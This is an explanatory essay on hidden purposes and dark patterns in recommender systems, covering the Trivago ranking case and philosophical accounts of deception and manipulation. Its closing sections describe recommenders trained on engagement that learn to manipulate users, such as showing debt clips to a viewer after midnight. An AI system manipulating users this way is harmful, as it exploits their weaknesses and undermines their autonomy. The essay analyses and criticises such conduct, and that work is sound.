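# Dark Patterns and Undisclosed Intended Functions in Recommender Systems

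## What a recommender is built to do and what its users are told

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as posts in a social feed, results in an online shop, or the next songs in a playlist. Nobody can look through every hotel or video on a large platform, so people rely on the platform's ordering. The company that runs the system, its operator, decides what goes at the top. It may choose what the user is likely to want, what earns the operator most, or what keeps people on the site longest, and a user looking at the list often cannot tell which.

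A recommender has an undisclosed intended function when its operator deliberately builds in a purpose and does not tell users about it. A related term, "dark pattern", means a design that deceives or manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make. It usually refers to buttons, menus and wording, but a ranking can have the same effect with nothing odd on the screen. People who study these practices disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with them. Some see deception, some see manipulation that disclosure would not fix, and some see an ordinary commercial service whose business model everybody knows.

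### The Trivago case

Trivago runs a website that collects prices for the same hotel room from many booking sites. In television advertisements that ran in Australia from January 2016, a presenter said Trivago made it easy to find "the ideal hotel for the best price". The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued in 2018. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) describes in unusual detail how the site chose what to show.

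A search on Trivago brought up a list of hotels, each with one price in large green type above a green "View Deal" button. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee each time a visitor clicked through to them, whether or not the visitor booked, and these fees were Trivago's main income. Each booking site bid the fee it was willing to pay. Trivago left out any offer whose bid was below its minimum, however cheap the room. An algorithm scored the remaining offers using the room price, the bid, a multiplier that adjusted the bid, and several figures about the hotel and the competing offers. Trivago displayed each hotel's highest-scoring offer in green.

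Each side called a computer scientist, and the two worked from data for three dates and four cities. They agreed that a more expensive offer was ranked above a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. In those listings, the difference in fees explained the choice better than any other factor, and 95.9% of the winning offers had a higher fee than the cheapest offer. The price gaps were often small. The green price was within 1% of the cheapest in 63.1% of all listings and within 10% in 88.7%.

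The two sides' experts disagreed about how much the fee counted. The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, trained a statistical model to predict which offers had won. In that model, the fee had a relative importance of 53% to 59% and the room price about 1%. Trivago's expert, Parkes, instead varied the inputs to the algorithm and observed what changed. By that method, price came first, at 45.5% to 60%, and the fee second, at 33.8% to 44.8%. Parkes explained the difference by analogy with a neighbourhood where all the flats rent for about the same because nobody visits an overpriced one. A statistician who looked only at which flats found tenants would conclude that natural light matters and rent does not, when rent matters so much that the landlords have all had to match one another.

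The judge observed that the fee was a very significant factor even on Parkes's figures, but did not choose between the two methods because they measure different things. That seems right, and it also applies to other recommenders, since how much payment counts in a ranking depends on what it is compared with. Parkes also argued that a high bid is a sign of a good offer, because booking sites would bid more where visitors tend to go on to book. The court did not accept this, because neither expert could see how the booking sites set their bids.

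The court held that Trivago had misled consumers into thinking that the green offer was the cheapest or better in some other way. Until October 2017, nothing on the site suggested otherwise. After that, visitors who moved the cursor over an information button could read that compensation from booking sites played a part, and from April 2019 the words "How payments to us affect ranking" stood beside the button. The court found that the misleading impression lasted through all these changes, up to the end of the trial in September 2019. Trivago lost its appeal in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), as the regulator, the ACCC, announced in *trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*.

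In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the court ordered Trivago to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million and barred it for five years from repeating the claim about the top offer. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. Visitors had clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest. The court estimated the resulting loss to consumers at roughly A$30 million, based on agreed assumptions about how many clicks led to bookings.

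### From candidates to a ranked list

A social feed follows similar logic to Trivago, which was choosing among a handful of prices for one room, but the feed chooses among far more items and does it in stages. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a typical sequence. The system first gathers candidate posts from several sources. A model then predicts how likely the member is to take each of several actions on each post, such as liking it, commenting on it or lingering over it. The system combines those predictions into one score, sorts the posts by score, and applies further business rules before the member sees anything.

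The predictions come from records of past behaviour. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), the system in effect predicts how a user will react to a post from how similar people have reacted to similar posts, much as an insurer prices a driver from the accidents of other drivers. The paper also gives an example of a rule applied after scoring. If the best-scoring posts all come from one creator, the system may put other creators' posts between them, typically because variety keeps people engaged for longer.

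Most of what matters for disclosure happens in the scoring step. Its general form is:

score(u, i) = w₁·p₁(u, i) + w₂·p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ·pₙ(u, i) + b(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the item. Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take a certain action on the item, and each w is the weight that the operator attaches to that action. The last term, b, covers business considerations such as a payment from a seller, a profit margin or a bonus for the operator's own products. Some systems also use predicted amounts, such as expected viewing time, in place of probabilities. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper on Instagram's feed, calls the weighted sum of engagement predictions a "value model" and reports that such models determine what people see on many major platforms.

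Suppose, as an invented example, that a recommender gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. Post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.30 (0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 10). Post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.45 and ranks first. If the operator cuts the weight of a comment to 2, A ranks first by 0.22 to 0.13. If the operator instead keeps the original weights and adds 0.20 to A's score because someone paid for it, A ranks first by 0.50 to 0.45. In both cases the user sees A above B, and nothing on the screen shows whether the operator changed the weight of comments or sold the placement.

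In a shop, the formula can also determine whether the ranking favors buyers or sellers. *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) gives a simple version in which the score is v − αp, where v is the estimated worth of the offer to the user, p is its price, and α is a number the operator picks. With α = 1, the shop ranks offers by what the buyer gains after paying. With α = 0, it ignores price. Suppose the operator gives weight λ to the buyer's gain and 1 − λ to the seller's profit. If the sellers' costs are the same, the ranking follows the same formula with α = 2 − 1/λ. Equal weights give α = 0, because the price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. If λ is below one half, α is negative, and the more expensive of two equally good offers ranks higher.

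### Objective, proxy, stated purpose and side effect

Arguments about recommenders often go wrong because people use one word, "purpose", for several different things.

The ranking objective is the quantity the operator built the system to maximize, which in a feed is usually the weighted sum above. The stated purpose is what the operator tells users the system is for. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes the dominant account in the research literature, which is that recommenders estimate what users prefer and use the estimate to recommend good items. Operators tend to describe their systems to the public in similar terms. But a computer cannot measure whether an item is "good" until somebody defines the word, as Milano, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*. A shop might count a recommendation as good if it ends in a purchase.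 A news site might want relevance and count clicks as the nearest thing it can record. The click is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that cannot be measured.

LinkedIn says in its paper that the feed exists to give members access to ideas, learning and inspiration. The system does this by optimising for a variety of actions, including spending more than a set time on a post and liking, commenting on or sharing it. There is nothing sinister in using these actions as a stand-in, since comments are easier to count than learning. But a member who knows only the stated purpose knows rather little about what moves a post up the page.

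Unintended side effects are a separate case, and the Instagram paper describes one. Some people like nearly everything they see, so their predicted chance of liking any post is high. This gives the like signal extra weight throughout their feeds, whatever a particular post adds. The paper proposes a correction that separates a viewer's ordinary level of liking from the excess that one post produces.

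### What counts as an undisclosed intended function

The philosophy of artefacts studies what it is for a made thing to have a function. In this field, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas argue that designers pass on a use plan along with an object, meaning a series of actions with the object that will achieve some goal. The plan for a kettle is to fill it, switch it on and pour. Users rarely know how the object works and do not need to, provided that the plan is sound and that following it does what they think it does.

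Trivago's television advertisement told viewers to go to the site, type in a destination, pick the dates with two clicks, and search. This was a use plan, and its stated goal was to find the ideal hotel at the best price. The plan didn't mention that visitors who followed it would also deliver clicks to whichever booking site had bid well for them. Such an omission is troubling when the designer wants the effect and users bring it about by following the instructions. Many objects have other effects that their use plans omit and nobody minds, such as a refrigerator warming the kitchen.

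An undisclosed intended function, then, is something a recommender does that meets four conditions:

1. The operator chose it. It built the function in, or discovered it later and kept it for the sake of what it does.
2. It shapes the ranking. Without it, at least some users would see a different selection or order.
3. The operator does not tell users about it, in words and in a place where an ordinary user would learn of it before relying on the ranking.
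4. Knowing would matter. A fair number of users would choose differently, or trust the ranking less.

The first condition excludes accidents such as Instagram's habitual likers. Some cases are hard to classify, because operators measure their systems constantly and soon learn of side effects they didn't intend. An operator that leaves a side effect in place because removing it would cost money has arguably adopted it, while one that leaves it because nobody has found a fix may be careless but has not given the system a hidden function.

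The third condition is a matter of degree, as Trivago's hover text shows, and it concerns what a recommender is meant to do, not the details of how it works. Milano and colleagues note that operators guard those details as industrial secrets, and they have some legitimate reasons to. A restaurant can keep its recipes secret, but diners have a stronger claim to know that their waiter earns a commission on the fish. *Maximal Transparency for Online Recommender Systems* makes a similar distinction, arguing that platforms may use user data for purposes beyond making recommendations and that users arguably have a right to know about those purposes.

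The fourth condition excludes a lot of engineering that users never hear about and would not care about, such as a filter for duplicate posts.

Trivago meets all four. The judge found that the company had designed its algorithm intentionally, meaning not by accident, but made no finding about the company's state of mind. The fee was a very significant factor in which offer the algorithm put on top. The judge accepted that the site had not made the true situation clear to consumers in any meaningful way, and inferred that nearly all of those who clicked on a more expensive green offer would have taken the cheapest one if they had understood. That inference is easiest to believe where the price gap was large, since someone who stood to save only a dollar might well have stayed with a booking site they knew.

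The definition does not imply that such a function is wrong. An operator could meet all four conditions while trying to help users, for example by quietly demoting crash diets in teenagers' feeds.

### The purposes an operator can have

In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) try to map the whole range of objectives a platform's recommendations may serve. They start from a benchmark of independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend to the user, and compare it with fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart from it.

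Six of the fifteen aim at immediate value. The platform steers users towards sales on which it takes a cut, its own products, or paid placements. This group also includes showing items to learn what a user prefers, since the platform gains data in return. Five more aim at future value. These include engagement and retention, making users dependent on the platform's other services, and keeping rivals from reaching them directly. The last four concern influence, welfare and integrity, and range from persuasion on behalf of third parties to public-interest goals and the platform's own safety.

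The mixture in the last group shows that a recommender can depart from independent advice without betraying the user. Demoting a fraudulent seller, for example, counts as a departure under this scheme. An unsorted list would not be a better neutral standard because, as Franck and Peitz argue in their paper on foreclosure, selecting and ordering are part of the service people come for.

The taxonomy is less informative about a given operator's objective, because the same practice can serve several. A shop may rank its own brand first to take a margin, or because it has found that those products arrive on time and are rarely returned. The ranking would look the same to an outsider in either case.

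### Dark patterns in the interface and in the ranking

Harry Brignull, a user interface designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks that get people to buy or sign up for things they did not mean to. His first catalogue, drawn from shopping and travel sites, included the bait and switch, in which the user sets out to do one thing and something else happens, and "confirmshaming", in which the button for declining is worded to embarrass the user.

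Academic taxonomies followed, and *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) reviews several of them. Conti and Sobiesk classify interfaces that attack or exploit their users, Bösch and colleagues classify tricks for extracting personal data, and Gray and colleagues fold many of Brignull's types into broader categories such as nagging and obstruction. The paper then derives five characteristics from what the types have in common. A design can have several of these at once. It may burden some choices more than others, hide how it steers people, induce false beliefs, obscure or delay information users need, or restrict the choices on offer.

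Their definition, like the older ones, refers to user interface design, so read strictly it excludes rankings. Most of the characteristics still apply to rankings. Trivago hid the influence of fees from visitors, left them with a false belief about the green price, and withheld the fact that would have corrected it. Its minimum bid also restricted their choices, since some cheap rooms never appeared on the page.

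A dark pattern in the interface affects how someone chooses among the options shown, while one in the ranking affects which options are shown and can differ from one user to the next. Trivago's site had both. Above the green price, it showed a higher price in red, struck through as if it were the old price of the same room, though it sometimes belonged to a more expensive category of room. One employee had written in an internal email that fonts and colours were known to change what users did. The algorithm picked the offer and the formatting made it look like a bargain, and either would probably have worked less well alone.

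Dark patterns in an interface are also easier to detect than an undisclosed ranking method, because they appear on the screen. Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that collected the text of product pages from about 11,000 shopping sites, then sorted through it and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites. Such a program could not have detected how Trivago ranked offers, because a price shown in green looked the same whether it was chosen on merit or for its fee. The Australian court needed the company's code and data, and even then its two experts could not agree on whether price or payment had mattered more.

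## The view that a hidden purpose is deception by the designers

Someone who learns that hotels paid for their places on a "recommended" list will probably complain of being deceived. On one view, that complaint is literally true, and the hidden purpose is wrong because the people who build and run the system deceive its users in the ordinary sense in which one person deceives another. If so, ordinary moral ideas about honesty already cover recommenders without a new theory.

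### What it takes to deceive someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, so an attempt that leaves nobody with a false belief is not deception.

Lying differs from deception. On the most widely accepted account, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person so that they will believe it. It is still a lie if nobody believes it. Lying also requires a statement, whereas people can deceive through their actions, as in Kant's example of packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

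People can also deceive by telling the truth. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement meant to make the hearer infer something false.

A common amendment to the definition adds that a person can deceive by sustaining a false belief. Whether silence can deceive is more controversial. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan argued that a person can deceive someone by merely allowing them to acquire or keep a false belief, or by preventing them from learning a truth. James Edwin Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that keeping people in the dark is arguably not deception at all. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different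 from thinking that it is Riga. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, takes a middle position, that deliberately withholding information is deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

### The argument in steps

Suppose, as an invented example, that a social network adds a bonus to the ranking score of posts from companies that buy advertising on the site, and does not mark those posts in any way. The argument against the operator runs as follows:

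1. From the feed's label and layout, users will naturally come to believe that the operator chose and ordered the posts for their sake.
2. That belief is false to a degree that matters, because some posts are near the top on account of the bonus, and the operator knows it.
3. The operator gains from the belief, and presents the feed as it does so that users will form the belief or keep it.
4. Anyone who intentionally causes or sustains a belief that they know to be false deceives the person who holds it.
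5. So the operator deceives its users.

The fourth step only restates the definition, so any disagreement has to be about the first three. To conclude that the operator does wrong, the argument's defenders need the further premise that deceiving people is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, offer one basis for this premise in what they call normative autonomy, a person's right to make choices about their own life without others arbitrarily overriding their preferences. If an operator encourages a false belief that leads a user to trust a feed, the user has not had a fair chance to decide whether to trust it.

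The operator's gain, in the third step, is evidence of intent rather than part of the definition of deception. It is fairly weak evidence, since businesses profit from many mistakes they did nothing to cause. A gym, for example, profits when members overestimate how often they will come. An operator's response to discovering the mistake is stronger evidence. If the network tried the label "Posts for you, including some from our advertisers", saw that people clicked less, and went back to the old label, it could hardly claim that the false belief was an accident.

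### A false statement, a half-truth and silence

How well the argument works depends on what the operator has told its users. If the network's help page reads "Advertisers have no influence on the order of your feed," every step of the argument holds for users who read and believe that sentence. The sentence is also a lie if the people responsible for it know about the bonus, even if nobody opens the page. A careful operator has little reason to take this risk, because a vaguer sentence will serve the same purpose.

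The label "Posts that matter to you" is hard to call false. The network does predict what each person will respond to and sorts posts mostly by those predictions, and "matter" can mean almost anything. If the label deceives anyone, it does so by inviting the inference that the posts are there because they matter to the reader. That inference seems natural, since people who hear one reason for a choice usually take it to be the main one. Suppose a friend recommends a restaurant "because you love Thai food" but doesn't mention that he owns half of it. His remark is true, but most people would still feel deceived when they found out.

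How well the second step holds here depends on how much the bonus changes what users see. The belief that the operator chose the posts for the user is close enough to true if the bonus moves one post in a thousand, but if it decides the top three posts on most days, the belief is false in the same way as Trivago's customers' belief about the green price. The argument has no threshold, but the fourth condition for an undisclosed intended function, that knowing about it would matter to users, could serve as one.

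*Machine Learning Manipulation as Treachery*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, locates the deception earlier, when a company collects data. It argues that companies such as Facebook led users to believe that recommenders existed to personalise their experience, when the main purpose was to discover when they were vulnerable. The article calls this treachery, meaning deception that aims at power over the victim and gets it by co-opting the victim's own agency. In its view, users who clicked on what they liked, thinking they were teaching the system their tastes, were giving companies the means to influence them.

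On this account, treachery is wrong even if the company never uses its power, much as it would be wrong to befriend a neighbour to learn when their house is empty, even if no burglary followed. Proponents of the deception view can therefore answer operators who say that nobody was harmed. But the charge of treachery depends heavily on the claim about the main purpose. If a company built a recommender to personalise and only later noticed that the data revealed people's weak moments, it would not have collected the data treacherously, though it might go on to do something just as bad with it.

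If the feed has no label and the operator has never told anyone how it orders posts, the first step has to rely on the layout and on what people expect of such products. The third step is weaker still, because the operator has done nothing to produce the belief beyond running the service. Chisholm and Feehan would say that letting the belief stand can be enough to deceive. Without limits, though, that view makes nearly everyone a deceiver, since people routinely let strangers' mistakes pass. So blaming an operator for its silence requires a reason why it should have spoken.

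### When an operator owes its users candour

A duty of candour is a duty to disclose information without being asked. A financial adviser who earns a commission on a fund has this duty towards a client. Someone selling a used bicycle mostly does not, although they must answer questions honestly. To extend the deception argument to silence, its defenders have to show that recommender operators are more like the adviser than the seller.

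People who hold this view have a reasonable case. Operators encourage users to rely on their selections with words like "recommended" and "for you", and users have no practical way to check those selections. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* draws a parallel between technology and medicine, two fields in which providers have far more information and power than the people who depend on them. When providers know so much more, requiring them only to answer questions does little to protect people who do not know what to ask.

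A supermarket may put its most profitable cereal at eye level without announcing it, and few people would call that deceit. A defender of the operator can argue that ranking a list is similar. This is plausible for a page headed "Products" but much less so for one headed "Recommended for you", because that heading offers to choose for the user, which the supermarket never did. An operator's duty to be candid therefore seems stronger the more it presents its ordering as advice.

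If an operator has a duty to disclose, breaking it is wrong whether or not silence counts as deception, so Mahon's dispute with Chisholm and Feehan matters much less in practice. But this also means that a definition of deception is not enough to show that a silent operator acts wrongly. The deception view needs a separate argument about what operators and users owe each other.

### Who does the deceiving

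So far, "the operator" has referred to many people. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) lists engineers, researchers, designers and other team members as the developers of recommenders, and notes that the platform's owner typically employs them. In the invented network, an engineer added the bonus to the scoring formula and never saw the label. A copywriter had written the label, "Posts that matter to you", two years earlier, when it was true. A product manager approved the bonus as one line in a quarterly plan. Perhaps none of the three both knew that users believed something false and intended them to keep believing it.

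Writing on dark patterns has tended to blame designers. In *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns*, Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää examined four of the most cited taxonomies of these designs. All four attribute malicious intent to designers, though several also allow for pressure from others or for accident. The review found little evidence for these claims about designers' intent. Individual designers rarely decide alone, and some studies have found managers and clients pushing designers into choices the designers thought ethically doubtful. The review suggests that definitions could just as well refer to "business intent" or "company intent".

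On the other hand, designers sometimes do have influence. Silvennoinen, Havinen and colleagues (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns*, asked 34 designers in Finland how much influence they had over design decisions in their latest project, and 23 rated it 6 or 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers recruited these volunteers through their own professional networks, and the volunteers mostly worked on interfaces, so the figure may not hold for engineers who tune rankings. The designers' companies generally had no policy on deceptive patterns, which left the matter largely to individual conscience.

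The most defensible view is that the firm is the deceiver. It publishes the label, sets the ranking objective, collects the money and decides which employees learn what. If a firm could escape the charge because its copywriters did not know about the bonus, it could always escape by keeping them ignorant. Individuals share the blame according to what they knew and could have changed. A product manager who has seen both the label and the bonus bears the most, and an engineer who knows about both and raises no objection bears some too.

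### Whether anyone intended a false belief

Operators can reply that they never meant users to believe anything false, and that someone in marketing chose the label because it sounded friendly.

The traditional definition is arguably too narrow for some cases. Suppose a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe convinces a woman that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition counts this as deception, because the man did not believe what he led her to believe. An operator that writes "chosen for you" without checking what its ranking maximises is in a similar position. An honest label can also become deceptive if the operator learns that users have misunderstood it and takes steps to preserve the misunderstanding.

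A subtler version of the objection accepts that the designers had the intention but questions its connection to any particular user. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, as saying its makers knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology". It describes the link between such an intention and the actual influence on one individual as "tenuous". That may be a problem for someone trying to explain why a certain post reached a certain person. It is less of a problem for the deception view, because an advertiser can lie to a television audience without knowing who is watching, and the deception view likewise concerns what users in general believe about the feed.

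The deception view cannot count real accidents as deception. Most of the philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on the question say that a person who unintentionally causes a false belief has misled someone but not deceived them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that a recommender trained to maximise engagement may learn manipulative tactics that its designers never intended. A law can cover such cases by not requiring intent. California's privacy rules, which Havinen and colleagues quote, treat an interface as a dark pattern if it substantially impairs users' choices, "regardless of a business's intent". Such a rule may protect people well, but it prohibits more than deceit.

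### Whether users believed anything at all

Perhaps most people scroll through a feed without asking what it is for. If they have no belief about its purpose, nobody has deceived them about it, because a person is deceived only if they end up with a false belief.

However, people can hold a belief without putting it into words. A patient who takes prescribed pills may never have thought "this doctor is not paid by the manufacturer", but would be dismayed to learn otherwise, which is a sign that they had assumed it. Similarly, whether a user feels cheated or indifferent on hearing about the advertisers' bonus probably indicates whether they held such a belief. Surveys would be needed to find out how many users did.

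Users who are not bothered by a hidden purpose may still have a complaint, though a smaller one. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that a system designed to achieve its goal by deceiving users can violate their normative autonomy even when experienced users see through it, as they often do with clickbait. The wrong is then the attempt to deceive, as with a lie that nobody believes. This argument does not extend to a feed that says nothing about its purpose, because its operator may not have tried to deceive anyone.

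### Deception that serves the user

One objection is that designers do deceive people, but that this is not always bad. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) define the term as deception aimed at benefiting the user as well as the developer, and complain that researchers have mostly ignored it. Pacific Standard describes several examples. In the 1960s, engineers had the first electronic telephone exchanges respond to a switching error by connecting the call to a wrong number, so that callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. Some rehabilitation robots under-report the force a patient is exerting so that the patient will push past a learned sense of weakness. Outside a care home in Düsseldorf there is a bus stop that no bus serves. Residents with dementia who set off for home wait there until someone gently invites them back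 inside.

One of the examples is Netflix's recommender. According to Adar, when Netflix's servers failed or could not keep up, the service switched from personalised suggestions to a simpler system that offered popular films. If it did so without telling viewers, Netflix sustained a false belief in those who thought the films had been chosen for them. It is hard to object strongly to this, since the alternative was probably an error message.

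Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, count recommenders among the designs that can be dark patterns. They conclude that dark patterns are ethically problematic but not always wrong, and that each case must be judged on its own facts. This is consistent with the deception view, under which an operator who deceives needs a justification, and helping the user is sometimes one.

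The difficulty is who decides what helps users. Prindle Institute (2016) reports a survey in which 51 of 70 employers had installed dummy thermostats, which reportedly cut service calls by over 75%. A psychologist called the false sense of control "mildly therapeutic", but the devices also benefited the staff who handled the calls. The article compares the thermostats with medical placebos, which raise a similar problem because a doctor who deceives a patient for the patient's good overrides informed consent. An operator judging its own ranking has even more reason to conclude that what is profitable is also good for users. deceptive.design's *Concluding thoughts*, the closing chapter of a book on deceptive patterns, warns designers and business managers against taking comfort in the belief that they are honest people who would never deceive anyone, because this belief discourages them from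 examining what their products do.

Consent is a better test than the operator's opinion. UX Magazine's *how deceptive is your persuasive design* defends deception where it serves people's best interests or where they have implicitly agreed to it, as the audience at a magic show has. A patient might well agree in advance to a robot that misreports force, and the exercise would fail if the robot gave the true figure each time. Few hidden purposes in a ranking resemble this case. A network that quietly demotes crash diets in teenagers' feeds could announce the policy, and it would still work. The advertisers' bonus would also still move posts up the page if it were announced, and the possibility that users would trust the page less is a poor reason to keep it secret.

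When designers in the Finnish survey defended deceptive patterns as good for users, they were mostly defending obstacles that users can see, and rarely concealment. Silvennoinen and colleagues collected 158 reasons for using deceptive patterns, of which 70 concerned benefits to users, 48 design and 40 business. Of the 70 reasons based on user benefit, 49 were about forcing users to do something or making a task harder, such as requiring a security update or adding a step before someone could delete health records. Only one was about "sneaking", which they defined as hiding, disguising or delaying information so that people do things they would otherwise object to, and it concerned free extra rewards.

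### The remedy this view implies

If the wrong lies in a false belief, operators should correct that belief by saying plainly what they built the system to do and who pays for it. The invented network could put two sentences at the top of the feed: "We order posts by how likely you are to react to them. Companies that advertise with us get a higher place." It would not have to publish its code or weights.

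On this argument, a correction has to appear where people form the mistaken belief, which is usually next to the label and not in the terms of service. It also has to contradict that belief. "We use many signals to show you relevant posts" would be another true but misleading statement. A network that had published a falsehood would need to withdraw it, and one that had said nothing would need to disclose the purpose only if it owed its users candour. An operator can instead remove the bonus, which would make the old label true.

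People who hold this view tend to favour disclosure because it leaves both sides free to choose. The operator can keep selling placement, and users can discount the top posts, look elsewhere, or accept a few favoured advertisers in exchange for a free service. Whatever users choose, they know as much about the list's purpose as the operator does. By the same reasoning, someone who reads and understands the notice but keeps scrolling can no longer complain of deception, even if they stay on the site far longer than they meant to.

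## The view that the wrong is manipulation, which disclosure does not cure

Many critics of recommenders think something is wrong with a feed that keeps people longer than they meant to stay, even when nobody has deceived them. They call this manipulation and doubt that disclosure can fix it. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and whether disclosure can fix it depends on the answer.

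A video app might start a new clip as soon as the last one ends, using a recommender that picks each clip to maximize viewing time. The operator might disclose this in a line above the player: "We choose what plays next to keep you watching for as long as we can." Viewers who read and believed that line would have no false belief about what the feed is for.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The weaknesses may be biases that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or something particular to one person, such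 as anxiety about money.

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion, which both work in the open. One way to manipulate people is to plant a false belief, but other ways involve no falsehood. Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist who advertises online. If the advertisement appears only to people who seem to be depressed, and only at the times of day when they probably feel worst, it is manipulative even if every word is true.

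The main harm, in their view, is to autonomy, by which they mean people's capacity to decide for reasons they recognise and endorse as their own. They regard wasted money as secondary. A well-meaning manipulator who steers someone into eating better and exercising may make them healthier, but that person no longer understands their own behaviour. Manipulation can still be right, for instance when nothing else will save a life.

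On this account, the video app may not be manipulating anyone. Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, they can weigh it like anything else that bears on a decision. A viewer who has read the notice and lets the next clip play is like a diner who orders pudding because the waiter has wheeled a tempting dessert trolley to the table, where the diner can plainly see it.

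However, the notice reveals only the aim. The recommender may have learned to show one viewer clips about debt after midnight because they keep that viewer watching longest, and the viewer would have no easy way of finding this out. Susser and colleagues accept that telling people they are a target does not neutralise manipulation. People would also need to know who is influencing them, by what strategy and why. A notice that explained all of this would overwhelm them, so a readable one has to leave most of it out. On the hidden-influence account, complete disclosure would cure the wrong, but an operator can hardly provide it for a system that treats each viewer differently.

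### Manipulation in plain sight

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks that manipulation need not be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he borrows a case in which a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels, though she may know perfectly well what he is doing. In another case, closer to recommenders, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

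Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman's flattery would not be manipulation when the customer saw through it, so what the salesman had done would depend on how alert the customer was. Klenk adds that governments that accepted this view might focus on educating users when they ought to restrain companies.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account have an answer that covers the salesman but not the baby products. "Manipulate", like "deceive", may apply only when the attempt succeeds, and a salesman who fails to manipulate is still to blame for trying. Susser and colleagues describe the attempt at covertness as central. But the baby-product advertisements worked on someone who understood them. The disagreement about her case comes down to whether she was manipulated or merely tempted, and people's intuitions differ.

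On Klenk's own account, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person may have for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness, but later changed the term to indifference because manipulators often plan with great care. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) compares this indifference to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false, a bullshitter does not care whether what they say is true. Even good arguments can be manipulative on this account, as when a politician reasons carefully with voters only because doing so wins votes.

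The video app plays the next clip automatically, and selects that particular clip, because doing so keeps people watching. If a different clip had been expected to add ten seconds of viewing while giving the viewer less reason to watch, the app would have played that one. On Klenk's account, the app is therefore manipulative with or without the notice. It might not be if the operator had chosen clips by what viewers later said was worth their time, and had kept autoplay only because it helped viewers find such clips.

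Klenk holds that a method which reveals reasons by chance is still manipulative, because what matters is why the manipulator chose it. An operator could object that viewing time is evidence of good reasons, since people tend to finish films they like, but the objection fails if the operator would have used the same method without that correlation.

### When no designer chose the means

The video app's recommender tried many sequences of clips, recorded how long people watched, and adjusted its predictions so that the sequences that kept people watching became more common. This process led it to play clips about debt after midnight. The engineers had chosen the system's goal, but nobody at the company had decided to show those clips at that hour. This poses a difficulty for the hidden-influence account, which requires the influence to be intentional.

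Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes an imaginary engineer at Instagram who wants to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views extreme-right propaganda alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are repelled, but both groups keep watching. The engineer had no idea this would happen, so it is hard to say the engineer manipulated the viewers.

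Removing intention from the definition would make it too broad. In another of the post's examples, Daniel has been sober for three months when he sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he is suddenly desperate for a drink. The sight bypasses his reasoning, but the stranger has not manipulated him. "Manipulative Machines" excludes such cases by counting an influence that bypasses people's reasoning as manipulation only if its tendency to do so helps explain why the influence is there. The effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger has that face, whereas the propaganda is in the feed because it makes people watch more than they would have rationally chosen to.

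Klenk offers a similar solution, replacing the manipulator's intention with the function of the influence. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designer intended. Likewise, the clips about debt are in the feed because they lengthen viewing, not because they show anyone a reason to watch. That is enough to make them manipulative, regardless of what the engineers knew.

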